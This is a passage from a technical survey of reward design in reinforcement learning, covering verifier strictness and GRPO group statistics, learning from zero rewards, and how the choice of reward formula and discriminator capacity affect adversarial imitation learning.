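Their analysis starts from how a softmax policy learns. In the simplest case, where changing the policy's raw output for one answer leaves the others alone, the raw output for answer y rises at the rate

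π(y) × (r(y) − V),

where π(y) is the answer's probability and V is the policy's current average reward. An answer can therefore gain quickly because it is very good or because it is already common.

Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.001, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.1, and all other answers have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.818. The mediocre answer's raw output rises at a rate of 0.16 and the best answer's at 0.0018, about 90 times more slowly. The policy concentrates on the mediocre answer. Nearly all its samples then earn the same reward, so learning stalls.

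If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, only the best answer's raw output rises. Shang and colleagues proved that this error can shorten training by an arbitrarily large amount when the best answer is rare enough at the start. In the example, the same error cuts the initial reward variance from 0.30 to 0.004. A high initial variance shows that the reward can start rising quickly, but the policy may then get stuck on a mediocre answer.

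A wrong score for an answer is mostly harmless if it stays below the policy's current average reward, because the answer then rarely gains probability. It is also mostly harmless if the policy almost never produces that answer. Shang and colleagues used the first case to define a harm-aware accuracy, which does not penalize a wrong ranking if all the worse answers score below the policy's average reward.

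The experiments used 13 reward models and four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. Accuracy on a public benchmark, RewardBench 2, predicted the gain much less well than accuracy on examples from the training set. No accuracy score in these experiments was reliable enough to replace a short trial run.

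### Pass-or-fail verifiers

A pass-or-fail verifier is the sharpest reward possible, and testing it is mostly a matter of counting. Besides the reward variance, which is p(1 − p) for a success rate of p, the useful figure is how often group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) gets a mixed group, one with both successes and failures. All G attempts in a group succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so the chance of a mixed group is

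1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

| Success rate p | Reward variance | Mixed groups, G = 8 | Mixed groups, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 99.2% | almost 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 83.2% | almost 100% |
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 33.7% | 96.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 7.7% | 47.4% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.64% |

*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when p is small, the chance of at least one success in a group of G attempts is roughly G × p. Larger groups therefore don't reduce the number of attempts needed per success. At p = 0.0001, the agent needs about 10,000 attempts per success, whether in groups of 8 or 64.

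Once a group is mixed, even a single success gives a useful update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that if k of G attempts succeed, the GRPO update equals

√(k(G − k))/G × (average score function of the successes − average score function of the failures).

The first factor is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With eight attempts, it is 0.33 for one success and 0.50 for four, so a group with one success still gets two thirds of the weight of an evenly split group. Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, squares this factor, which lowers the ratio to 44 per cent. GRPO learns slowly on hard tasks mainly because they rarely produce a group with both successes and failures.

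The average success rate can hide this problem. An agent that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the other half has an average of 50 per cent but no mixed groups. A better measure is the fraction of tasks with non-zero reward variance, which *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines for this purpose. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends logging from the first step the share of groups with no reward variance, because that share can grow as the agent masters the easier tasks.

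Small samples also make it hard to tell whether success is rare or impossible. After ten failures in a row, the upper limit on the success rate is 26 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, and after 1,000 it is 0.3 per cent.

*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a verifier that was too strict for its agent. An answer passed only if it met every criterion in a rubric, and only 21 of 6,000 answers did. Divided into groups of six, those answers make 1,000 groups, of which at most 21 could contain both passes and failures. Some failed answers met around 90 per cent of the rubric. Graded versions of the same reward gave a non-zero score to 62.2 per cent of answers and produced variance on most prompts.

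Partial credit can also leave the agent stuck at a mediocre answer, as Shang and colleagues' theory predicts. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to write responses that met two constraints at once. One such constraint was starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 only if the response met both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward let it learn both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work.

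The exceptions included cases where partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed. If complete successes almost never occur, an all-or-nothing reward gives the agent almost nothing to learn from. Shang and colleagues cite earlier work in which switching from partial credit to the all-or-nothing reward worked better than using the all-or-nothing reward throughout.

### When no attempt succeeds

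In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied an agent that never succeeds at the start of training. The agent was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its task uses a star-shaped graph, in which several branches of equal length lead out from a centre. The model receives a list of the connections and must give the path from the centre to a named endpoint. The reward is 1 for the correct path and 0 otherwise.

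On graphs with three branches of three nodes each, the model initially succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. The researchers sampled five answers per question, and at that success rate about 67 per cent of groups would contain both correct and incorrect answers. All four training methods they tried solved this version. A sharp reward was enough because the model already succeeded sometimes before training.

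On graphs with ten branches of ten nodes, the model never succeeded and all four methods failed. Dr. GRPO failed as expected, since it had only zeros to compare. The other three had features meant to help with rare rewards:

- VinePPO scores each step of an answer by how much it changes the chance of success, which it estimates by completing the answer several times from that point. No completion succeeded, so every step scored zero.
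- Progress rewards also score individual steps, but a separate model, called the prover, completes the answers. The original prover never succeeded either.
- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning rewards the model for getting at least one of several answers right, to encourage variety. With failure almost certain, it produced very large negative updates, and the model began repeating the same characters.

Prakash and Buvanesh then gave the second of these step-scoring methods stronger provers, which solved the hard graphs 65 and 85 per cent of the time. About half of the steps now received non-zero scores, but the model still learned nothing useful and often produced repetitive text, which shows that a reward can vary without teaching the agent the task. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers behaved too differently from the model being trained.

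Adding easier graphs to the training set solved the problem without any change to the reward or the algorithm. The model learned the hard task when trained on equal numbers of ten-by-ten graphs and graphs with five branches of five nodes. Much easier graphs didn't help. When the easier graphs had two branches, the model often explored only two branches of the hard graphs before answering. When they had five branches of two nodes, it relied on looking up a single connection. In both cases the training reward stalled near 0.5, because the model learned only the easy half of the data. A mixture of all four kinds of graph also worked, so the researchers didn't need to know the right difficulty in advance.

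Another option is to start with a better policy. Prakash and Buvanesh report in a blog post on the same experiments that supervised training on a stronger model's correct answers also helped, although later learning then depends on the kinds of solution in those answers. The study covers one small model and one artificial task, and using easier tasks still requires some that the model can already solve.

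### Selecting tasks and reweighting rare successes

If the training set already contains tasks of suitable difficulty, the agent can spend more of its attempts on them. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) reports that choosing prompts uniformly wastes about half of all generated answers on uniform groups, in which every answer gets the same reward. Its method sorts prompts into nine bins by how many of eight answers the untrained model gets right, then directs training towards the bins with the most reward variance. This removed most of the uniform groups in every configuration tested. Another common remedy, used in the DAPO algorithm, is to discard uniform groups after generating them, but this still uses computation to generate the discarded answers.

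*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, giving rare successes more weight. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average success probability p, so each task contributes the gradient ∇p. Maximum likelihood, the usual objective in supervised learning, maximises the average of log p, so each task contributes ∇p/p. A task that the agent solves 1 per cent of the time therefore gets a weight of 100, and one it solves half the time gets a weight of 2.

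Their method, MaxRL, approximates this weighting with a small change to the standard estimate. Suppose K of N attempts succeed. The standard estimate adds up the score functions of the successful attempts and divides by N, whereas MaxRL divides by K. On average, this gives each task a weight of

(1 − (1 − p)^N)/p.

For p = 0.01, the weight is about 15 with 16 attempts and almost exactly 100 with 1,024, so MaxRL makes better use of rare successes. The weight can never exceed the number of attempts, N, and if no attempt succeeds, the update is zero.

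Tajwar and colleagues demonstrated the effect on ImageNet, an image classification dataset with 1,000 categories. They trained a network from scratch by having it guess categories and giving it a reward of 1 for each correct guess. At a starting success rate of about 1 in 1,000, a set of 1,024 guesses contains at least one success 64 per cent of the time. The standard policy-gradient method made no meaningful progress even with that many guesses per image. MaxRL, given enough guesses, closely matched ordinary supervised training. Since both methods had successes to learn from, the way they weight those successes must explain much of the difference.

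Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards as Labels*, change the weights in another way. They treat the verifier's verdict as a class label and train the policy as if it were a classifier of its own answers. Each answer gets a score s, the average over its tokens of log(new probability/old probability). The loss is

log(1 + Σ_correct exp(−s/τ)) + log(1 + Σ_wrong exp(s/τ)),

where τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates the two classes. Minimising it pushes the scores of correct answers above 0 and those of wrong answers below 0.

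The classification loss is meant to correct how GRPO weights individual tokens. In GRPO, a token's weight grows with the ratio of its new probability to its old one. A token in a correct answer therefore gets a weaker push if its probability has fallen, when it should get a stronger one. A token in a wrong answer can get an extremely large push if its probability has risen. Under the classification loss, no answer's weight can exceed 1/τ, and the weight of a correct answer increases as its score falls.

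On six mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 52.6 per cent, compared with 43.1 for GRPO, 45.9 for DAPO and 51.9 for GSPO, another GRPO variant. The small lead over GSPO suggests that other methods can achieve much of the gain over GRPO. The method also doesn't solve the zero-reward problem. If every answer is wrong, the loss still pushes down the probability of each one, but for answers of equal length the first such update averages to zero, because the score function averages zero under the policy.

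### Strict rewards learn slowly but end higher

Loosening the verifier can produce more successes, but it also has drawbacks. Patel, Lee and colleagues (2023) worked these out in *The RL Perceptron*, using a model simple enough to solve exactly. The agent is a single-layer network that makes T decisions in a row, each between two options. A fixed reference network determines which option is correct, and the agent's choices don't affect what it sees next. The agent receives a reward at the end if it got enough decisions right.

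At the start, each decision is correct with probability P = 1/2. If the reward requires all T decisions to be correct, the agent's alignment with the reference network initially grows at a rate proportional to P^(T−1), which is 1/4,096 for T = 13. The expected reward stays almost flat for a long time, longer for larger T, and then rises rapidly.

Patel and colleagues then fixed T at 13 and varied n, the number of correct decisions needed for a reward. An untrained agent gets all 13 right once in 8,192 attempts, at least 10 right in 4.6 per cent of attempts, and at least 7 right in half of them. Lowering n sped up early learning but worsened final performance, because the agent also received rewards for attempts with wrong decisions, which reinforced those decisions.

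A penalty for failure also shortened the flat period. But too large a penalty created a second stable outcome with poor performance, and the agent usually ended up there.

The trade-off also appeared in video games. In a modified version of Bossfight, the agent had to dodge projectiles for 100 steps with either one life or four. Agents trained with four lives improved faster at first, but those trained with one life eventually did better in tests with one life. Experiments with Pong and a deeper network showed a similar pattern.

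Shortening the task can speed up early learning without rewarding mistakes. In the solvable model, the best schedule started with short sequences of decisions and gradually lengthened them, while requiring every decision to be correct.

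## Choosing the formula that turns a score into a reward

A discriminator produces one number, the logit z, for each state-action pair. Designers use different formulas to convert z into a reward, so two agents trained with the same discriminator can receive very different rewards. The formula determines how much the reward differs between two poor attempts, whether the agent gains by ending an episode early, and how strongly the discriminator's errors affect training.

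### Five formulas and their slopes

The common choices are the probability D itself, log D, GAIL's −log(1 − D), and the logit z = log D − log(1 − D). Researchers often call the logit the AIRL reward, after adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, the method that popularised it. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* introduces a fifth choice, −z × exp(z), as the reward for its method, FAIRL.

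The slope of each formula with respect to the logit is the rate at which the reward changes as the logit rises. The slope of D is D(1 − D). By the chain rule, log D has slope D(1 − D)/D = 1 − D, and −log(1 − D) has slope D. The logit has slope 1 everywhere, and the FAIRL reward has slope −(1 + z)exp(z).

| Reward | Value at D = 0.001 | Value at D = 0.5 | Value at D = 0.999 | Slope at D = 0.001 | Slope at D = 0.5 | Slope at D = 0.999 |
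|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| log D | −6.91 | −0.69 | −0.001 | 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| −log(1 − D) | 0.001 | 0.69 | 6.91 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.999 |
| Logit | −6.91 | 0 | 6.91 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FAIRL | 0.007 | 0 | −6,900 | 0.006 | −1 | −7,899 |

The D = 0.001 columns usually describe an untrained agent. If it tries two clumsy movements with logits of −6.91 and −5.91, their rewards differ by 0.0017 when the reward is D or −log(1 − D), but by about 1 when it is log D or the logit.

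The choice of formula makes a large difference in the earlier one-dimensional example, where an action a succeeds if it is at least 5. With steepness k = 5, the policy gradient is 7.9 × 10⁻⁶ when the reward is D and 9.3 × 10⁻⁶ when it is −log(1 − D). The logit is a straight line, 5(a − 5), so its gradient is 5. Divided by the reward's standard deviation, the gradient is 1 for the logit, the highest possible value, and 0.015 for D. The gradient for log D is almost the same as for the logit. All four rewards use the same classifier, with the same decision boundary and ranking of actions, so part of the difficulty that people attribute to a sharp boundary comes from the formula.

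Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation doesn't make the formulas equivalent, because D also distorts the relative spacing between samples. For logits of −7, −6 and −3, the gap between the two worst samples is a quarter of the total range when the reward is the logit, but only 3 per cent when it is D. Rescaling doesn't change these proportions, so with D the agent still learns almost nothing about which of the two is better.

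The logit helps only if the network's raw score carries useful information far from the training data, and it often doesn't. GAIL's original discriminator used tanh units, whose outputs all level off at −1 or 1 far enough from the data, making the raw score constant. ReLU units don't level off for large inputs, so the score usually keeps a slope there, but no training example has determined its direction. A discriminator that has memorised the demonstrations has narrow peaks in its logit too.

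The size of the logit can also be misleading. If a discriminator separates its training data perfectly, doubling all its logits lowers the cross-entropy loss, so the logits can keep growing without the discriminator learning anything new. A program that returns only pass or fail has no logit.

### The divergence behind each formula

The formulas also differ in which mismatch between agent and expert they penalise. With the best possible discriminator, the logit equals log(p_expert/p_agent), so its average over the agent's behaviour is

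Σ p_agent log(p_expert/p_agent) = −KL(agent, expert),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. An agent that maximises this average mainly avoids behaviour that the expert never shows. For the FAIRL reward, the factor exp(z) = p_expert/p_agent cancels p_agent, and the average becomes −Σ p_expert log(p_expert/p_agent) = −KL(expert, agent). This divergence is large when the agent leaves out something the expert does. Orsini and colleagues note that such equivalences assume that all episodes have the same length.

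The exponential in FAIRL's formula can produce extreme rewards. The reward peaks at 0.37 where the agent visits a state-action pair about 2.7 times as often as the expert, and falls to −6,900 where the expert visits it 999 times as often as the agent. In Orsini and colleagues' comparison, FAIRL performed much worse than the other formulas, mainly with algorithms that reuse old experience. Limiting the size of its rewards helped considerably, which suggests that extreme values were part of the problem.

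### Sign and episode length

In many tasks an episode can end early, for example when a walking robot falls or a spacecraft lands. Ending the episode has the same effect as giving the agent a reward of 0 at every later step. The agent therefore gains by prolonging the episode if the other rewards are all positive, and by ending it if they are all negative.

Suppose the reward is D, the discount factor is 0.99, and finishing the task ends the episode with a single reward of 1. An agent that hovers forever just short of the goal, where D = 0.9, earns 0.9/(1 − 0.99) = 90, while one that finishes at once earns 1. A reward of log D can instead favour ending the episode early. An untrained walking robot whose movements all have D = 0.001 gets a discounted total of −6.91 if it falls after one step and about −438 if it stays up for 100 steps, so it learns to fall.

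*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that even a perfectly trained discriminator can reward detours. In its example, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent moves from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The best discriminator gives D = 1/2 for the step from 1 to 2, 0 for the step back, and 2/3 for the step to the goal. With the formula −log(1 − D), the rewards are 0.69, 0 and 1.10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the detour has a return of 2.44, compared with 1.78 for the expert's direct route.

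An agent can earn even more by going back and forth forever. If each expert step earns 1 and the step back earns 0, the cycle returns 1/(1 − γ²) and the direct route returns 1 + γ, so the cycle wins whenever γ exceeds 0.618. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) reports the same threshold. At γ = 0.99, the cycle returns about 50 and the direct route about 2. If the step back earns −1 instead, the cycle returns only about 0.5. This is the argument for using the logit as the reward, since it is positive for expert-like behaviour and negative for other behaviour.

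Early in training, though, the discriminator correctly classifies almost everything the agent does as non-expert, so nearly all the logits are negative and the agent again gains by ending the episode. Wang's experiments, which compared eight formulas on six simulated control tasks, show how severe this can be. They used five expert demonstrations and PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm. The table gives normalised returns for five of the formulas.

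| Reward | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d | BipedalWalker | HalfCheetah | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1.11 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| −log(1 − D) | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| Logit | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| log D | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| exp(D) | −0.01 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 1.11 | 0.91 |

In the first four tasks, the episode can end early if the robot falls. The two formulas with the steepest slopes for a poor agent failed on three of these tasks and did badly on the fourth. Every formula worked in HalfCheetah and Reacher, where episodes have a fixed length. The sign therefore mattered more than the slope in these tests. But a positive sign isn't enough. The reward exp(D) is always at least 1, and Wang suspects that giving this much reward for obviously wrong behaviour harms early learning. The algorithm also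 matters, since the logit did very well on BipedalWalker when Wang replaced PPO with TD3, an actor-critic method.

Wang concludes that the bias towards long episodes may be less common than people had thought, but the tasks in Wang's experiments mostly reward staying upright or moving well, so they were unlikely to reveal it. Kostrikov and colleagues tested a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. With −log(1 − D), the agent failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

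In tasks where long episodes are desirable, the bias can make a useless discriminator look good. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed a discriminator's output at 0.5 for every input, so the agent received 0.69 per step whatever it did. On Hopper, a one-legged robot that must not fall, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than an agent that copied the expert's actions. Training an agent on a constant reward is an easy control experiment that shows how much of a score comes from the reward's sign alone.

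### Removing the effect of episode length

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best when all episodes have the same length. When lengths vary, each extra step adds the constant to the total again, which can change the best policy. Potential-based shaping, by contrast, adds rewards in a way that leaves the best policy unchanged. The simplest remedy is to run every episode for the same fixed number of steps. In the hovering example, if the finished state continues to give a reward of 1 per step, finishing is worth 100 and hovering is still worth 90.

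If the environment has to stop, the designer can add an absorbing state, an artificial state that the agent enters at the end of an episode and never leaves. Kostrikov and colleagues add it to both the expert's and the agent's data, marked by an extra input, so that the discriminator learns how expert-like it is to have finished. The last step of an episode then returns

r(last pair) + γ × r(absorbing state)/(1 − γ)

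instead of r(last pair) alone. In practice, training was much more stable when the critic learned this value step by step than when the researchers inserted the formula directly. With this change, the simulated robot arm quickly learned both tasks from the human demonstrations.

Other experiments confirm that adding an absorbing state can change how well a formula works. *Discriminator Soft Actor Critic without Extrinsic Rewards* (Nishio, Kuyoshi and colleagues, 2020) used the logit as the reward, and performance on Hopper and Walker2D dropped sharply without an absorbing state. Orsini and colleagues compared formulas on tasks with variable episode length, where longer episodes usually meant better behaviour. −log(1 − D) did much better than the other formulas without an absorbing state, but lost this advantage with one. The logit was then best in every environment with demonstrations from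 a trained agent, and log D was only slightly worse. With human demonstrations, −log(1 − D) was best.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out that an absorbing state can still mislead the agent if episodes end in several ways. For example, a spacecraft's episode may end in a landing or a crash. If both lead to the same absorbing state, and the discriminator has learned that experts end up there, the agent collects that state's reward even after crashing.

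Equal episode lengths don't guarantee that the agent will finish the task either. In *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft from ten human demonstrations. When every episode ran to its time limit, the score of the agent trained with GAIL's usual reward fell from 258 to 170, and the agent hovered at the goal from some starting positions. The learned reward for switching off the engines after touchdown was only slightly higher than for other actions. This is a more likely cause than the bias towards long episodes, which the researchers blame, because all the episodes were equally long. Multiplying the reward D by a measure of how closely the behaviour resembled the demonstrations widened the difference in reward, and the agent scored 257. During training, though, it still alternated between partly hovering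 and landing.

### Noise in the discriminator

A formula with a steep slope at low D amplifies the discriminator's errors along with the useful differences. *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) analysed this for agents that learn at the same time as the classifier that rewards them. In one of the paper's tasks, the agent moves a small window over a cluttered image to find a handwritten digit, and the classifier tries to name the digit from what the window has shown. The usual reward is log q − log p₀, where q is the probability the classifier gives to the correct digit and p₀ is the probability of guessing it without looking.

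Let p be the probability that an ideal classifier would give, and let δ = q − p be the error, which averages zero. Expanding the logarithm around p gives

log q − log p ≈ δ/p − δ²/(2p²).

The first term averages zero but has variance Var(δ)/p². The second is always negative, so the reward is too low on average. If p = 0.1 and the classifier is equally likely to output 0.05 or 0.15, the errors in the logarithmic reward are −0.69 and 0.41, which average −0.14. If p = 0.9 and the errors in q are the same size, the reward errors are only −0.057 and 0.054. The logarithmic reward is therefore noisiest when the classifier gives the correct answer a low probability, as it often does early in training. With the linear reward q − p₀, the error is simply δ, which averages zero and isn't amplified at low p.

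Li and colleagues also clip the linear reward at zero, using max(q − p₀, 0), because looking at the image shouldn't usually lower the probability of the correct answer below that of a blind guess. They tested this reward on digit recognition, on a robot that counts partly hidden objects, and on a task in which an agent learns up to 128 distinguishable behaviours without outside reward. Agents trained with it learned faster and reached better final results than those trained with the clipped logarithmic reward or a reward of 1 for each correct classification. The advantage was especially large with 128 behaviours, where a blind guess has only a 1/128 chance of being correct and the logarithm amplifies errors most.

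To test whether noise was the cause, they repeated the digit task with a classifier that was already fully trained. All three rewards performed about equally well, so the linear reward's advantage must come mainly from coping better with a classifier that is still learning. This control directly supports the noise explanation, although each experiment used only three random seeds.

### Rewards without an upper limit

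GAIL's reward has the opposite weakness, because −log(1 − D) grows without limit as D approaches 1. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Gradient Explosion in Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found that this can ruin training when the policy is deterministic, meaning it always chooses the same action in a given state. They ran three such algorithms and two with random policies on three simulated robots, 11 times each. More than 36 per cent of the runs with deterministic policies failed, usually near the start, and never recovered. All the runs with random policies succeeded, but needed about ten times as much practice.

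A deterministic policy takes only one action in each state. If the expert's action is different, p_agent is zero at that action, so D* is 1 and the reward is infinite. Wang, Zhu and colleagues approximated such a policy with a bell-shaped distribution and let its width shrink to zero. They proved that the probability of the estimated gradient going to infinity is then at least the probability that the agent's action differs from the expert's. The gradient stays bounded if the width is fixed. In the experiments, the gradients of one deterministic algorithm exploded in four of 11 runs on Walker2d, and its discriminator's output came extremely close to 1 in several runs.

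They also argue that the logit is safer because it needs a higher D to exceed any given limit. For a limit of 5, however, −log(1 − D) exceeds it at D = 0.99326 and the logit at D = 0.99331. This difference is so small that it can hardly explain why the logit is more stable in practice. They have better evidence for their remedy, clipping the reward at 5, which greatly reduced the number of failed runs and kept the deterministic algorithm about ten times as data-efficient as PPO. Orsini and colleagues saw only small gains from clipping −log(1 − D), perhaps because many of their discriminators were already regularised.

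Using D as the reward also gives the reward an upper limit. In the support-weighting study, replacing −log(1 − D) with D raised GAIL's score on Ant from 1,013 to 3,413 (the expert scored 4,821). On Humanoid, the score rose from 8,781 to 10,133 and varied less between attempts. The two formulas performed similarly on the other four tasks.

### A formula found by automated search

Chirra and colleagues looked for a reward formula by testing candidates instead of deriving one from a divergence. They began with the logit, log D, −log(1 − D) and the FAIRL reward. They gave a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, pairs of formulas as code, along with their results, and it wrote new formulas that combined them. They then trained an agent with each new formula and compared its behaviour with the expert's using the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one set of points must move to match the other.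 The model combined the best formulas in the next round. The search tested 200 formulas in three hours on MinAtar's simplified version of the video game Space Invaders.

The winning formula, which they call DAIL, is

r(z) = 0.5 × sigmoid(z) × (tanh(z) + 1).

Since 0.5 × (tanh(z) + 1) equals sigmoid(2z), the reward is the product of two sigmoids, sigmoid(z) × sigmoid(2z). It always lies between 0 and 1, and for poor behaviour it is much closer to 0 than D or −log(1 − D) are.

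| Logit | DAIL | D | −log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.002 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| −1 | 0.032 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 1.31 |

On Space Invaders, DAIL brought the agent's behaviour 20 per cent closer to the expert's than GAIL's reward did and raised the score by 12.5 per cent. Chirra and colleagues also tested it on two other MinAtar games and on five robot tasks in the Brax simulator, with 16 random seeds each. It clearly beat all four starting formulas on the MinAtar games. On Brax, it had the best mean score, but its median was slightly below the logit's. DAIL also beat GAIL's reward when A2C, another policy-gradient algorithm, replaced PPO. The logit did poorly on MinAtar, where episodes vary in length, and slightly better than GAIL's reward on Brax, where every episode lasted 1,000 steps. This matches the effect of sign described above.

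DAIL succeeded even though its reward is almost flat at low D, where there is a case for a steep slope, because these agents rarely had very low logits. A large share of the state-action pairs they visited had logits between −1 and 0, with a tail reaching about −2 that Chirra and colleagues associate with random behaviour. DAIL's reward is almost zero in that tail but still distinguishes between moderately good actions. In a comparison on Space Invaders, the formulas that gave less reward for random behaviour did better: the full formula came first, sigmoid(2z) alone second and sigmoid(z) alone last. However, DAIL would be a poor choice with a saturated discriminator, because its reward is only about 10⁻⁹ at D = 0.001.

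The best formula therefore depends on the range of logits that the agent's behaviour produces, and the discriminator's regularisation can change that range. Chirra and colleagues compared DAIL with GAIL's reward under five regularisation settings on three MinAtar games, including the one used in the search. The table gives the average normalised scores.

| Discriminator regularisation | DAIL | GAIL's reward |
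|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Weight decay | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.85 | 0.73 |

DAIL won in three of the five settings. Its formula doesn't correspond to any standard divergence, so no theorem guarantees that the agent will match the expert. The formula also stays fixed throughout training, even as the logits shift. A second search on Space Invaders produced formulas of very similar shape, and DAIL was among the five best formulas in a search on Breakout, another MinAtar game. DAIL's success is therefore unlikely to be luck, but all the searches used simple games and similar discriminators. Before adopting DAIL or any other formula, a practitioner can plot the discriminator's logits for the current agent's behaviour and check that the formula has a useful slope over that range.

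## Limiting what the discriminator can tell apart

A reward formula uses only the discriminator's logit. If the discriminator recognises the agent by an irrelevant detail, such as a slight tremor in its movements, the logit contains little information about how well the agent is doing, and no formula can recover what is missing. Limiting the discriminator's capacity can make such details harder to use. The designer can shrink the network, withhold some of its inputs, train a small classifier on fixed features, or restrict how much information passes through the network, but each of these limits can also hide differences that matter.

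### Differences the discriminator can't represent

Suppose an expert steers around an obstacle on either side, taking action −1 half the time and +1 half the time. The discriminator is linear, so its logit for an action a is wa + b. An agent that always takes action 0 hits the obstacle, yet this discriminator can't tell it from the expert. A positive w raises the logit of the expert's actions at +1 and lowers the logit of those at −1 by the same amount. The second change increases the cross-entropy loss more than the first reduces it, so the best choice is w = 0. D is then 1/2 for every action, and the reward is constant.

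The same holds for any classifier that is linear in a set of features. At w = 0, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight is half the difference between the agent's average and the expert's average for that feature. The classifier can therefore beat guessing only if at least one average differs. Adding a² as a feature lets the classifier distinguish the agent from the expert in the example above, because the average of a² is 1 for the expert and 0 for the agent. But an agent that draws its actions from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has the same averages as the expert for both a and a², so even the larger classifier can't tell them apart.

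Theorists describe capacity by the discriminator's function class, the set of functions it can represent. The distance between expert and agent is then

d = the largest value of E_expert[f] − E_agent[f] for any f in the class,

where the class contains −f whenever it contains f. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of functions in the class, c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …, plus a constant. The expert's average reward then exceeds the agent's by at most (|c₁| + |c₂| + …) × d, so bringing d close to zero brings the agent close to the expert's performance. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) uses this condition to bound how far GAIL's agent can fall short. It also gives the extreme case of a class that contains only constant functions, where d is always zero however badly the agent performs. In the obstacle example, the true reward could be a², which isn't a multiple of a plus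 a constant, so the agent can lose the entire reward while d stays at zero.

A very rich class fails for a different reason: the discriminator learns from finite samples. Two recordings of the same expert in an environment with continuous states have no states in common, so a function that equals 1 on the first recording and −1 on the second gives a distance of 2, the largest possible for functions between −1 and 1. Longer recordings don't reduce this distance. *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (2019) proves that a class of all bounded functions doesn't generalise from samples in this way. With linear functions of slope at most 1 and a state with a standard deviation of 1, two recordings of 100 independent states typically differ by only about 0.14, and two recordings of 10,000 states by about 0.014.

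*On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) describes the resulting trade-off, in which a small class of discriminators generalises well but can make two policies look close when they aren't. The trade-off is harder with images, because demonstrations cover only a tiny part of the space of possible images. *Imitation Learning from Pixel-Level Demonstrations by HashReward* (2019) attributes GAIL's failure on the video game Qbert to a discriminator that became too powerful by overfitting its demonstrations.

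### Smaller networks and fewer inputs

The simplest way to limit a discriminator is to make its network smaller. Unity's *Training Configuration File*, a settings guide for a toolkit that trains game characters, suggests 64 to 256 units per hidden layer for a GAIL discriminator. Ho and Ermon's original version used 100, which is within that range. According to the guide, the network should be small enough to compress its input but large enough to distinguish demonstrated behaviour from the agent's.

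Even a small discriminator can tell the agent from the expert if a single input separates them. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) trained GAIL on a simulated version of Klask, a table game in which two players move magnetic pegs to knock a ball into a goal. The expert's commands never exceeded 0.2 metres per second in either direction. The agent could command up to 1.0, and after training it exceeded the expert's maximum on 99.65 per cent of steps. A discriminator could therefore separate the two almost perfectly with a single threshold on commanded speed, regardless of how well the agent played.

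One remedy is to give the expert and agent the same action limits. Another is to leave actions out of the discriminator's input, which is the default in Unity's toolkit. The agent then has to visit the same states as the expert but can reach them with different actions. According to Unity, this tends to be more stable, especially with imperfect demonstrations, but may slow learning.

Giving the discriminator fewer observations can also help. *Imitation by Predicting Observations* (2021) tested a version of GAIL that uses only observations, with a discriminator that saw either one frame or two consecutive ones. One frame generally worked better, notably for simulated humanoids, even though two frames contain more information, including about motion. Dropout has a related effect because it randomly switches off inputs or hidden units during training. Orsini and colleagues included it among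 the regularisers they compared.

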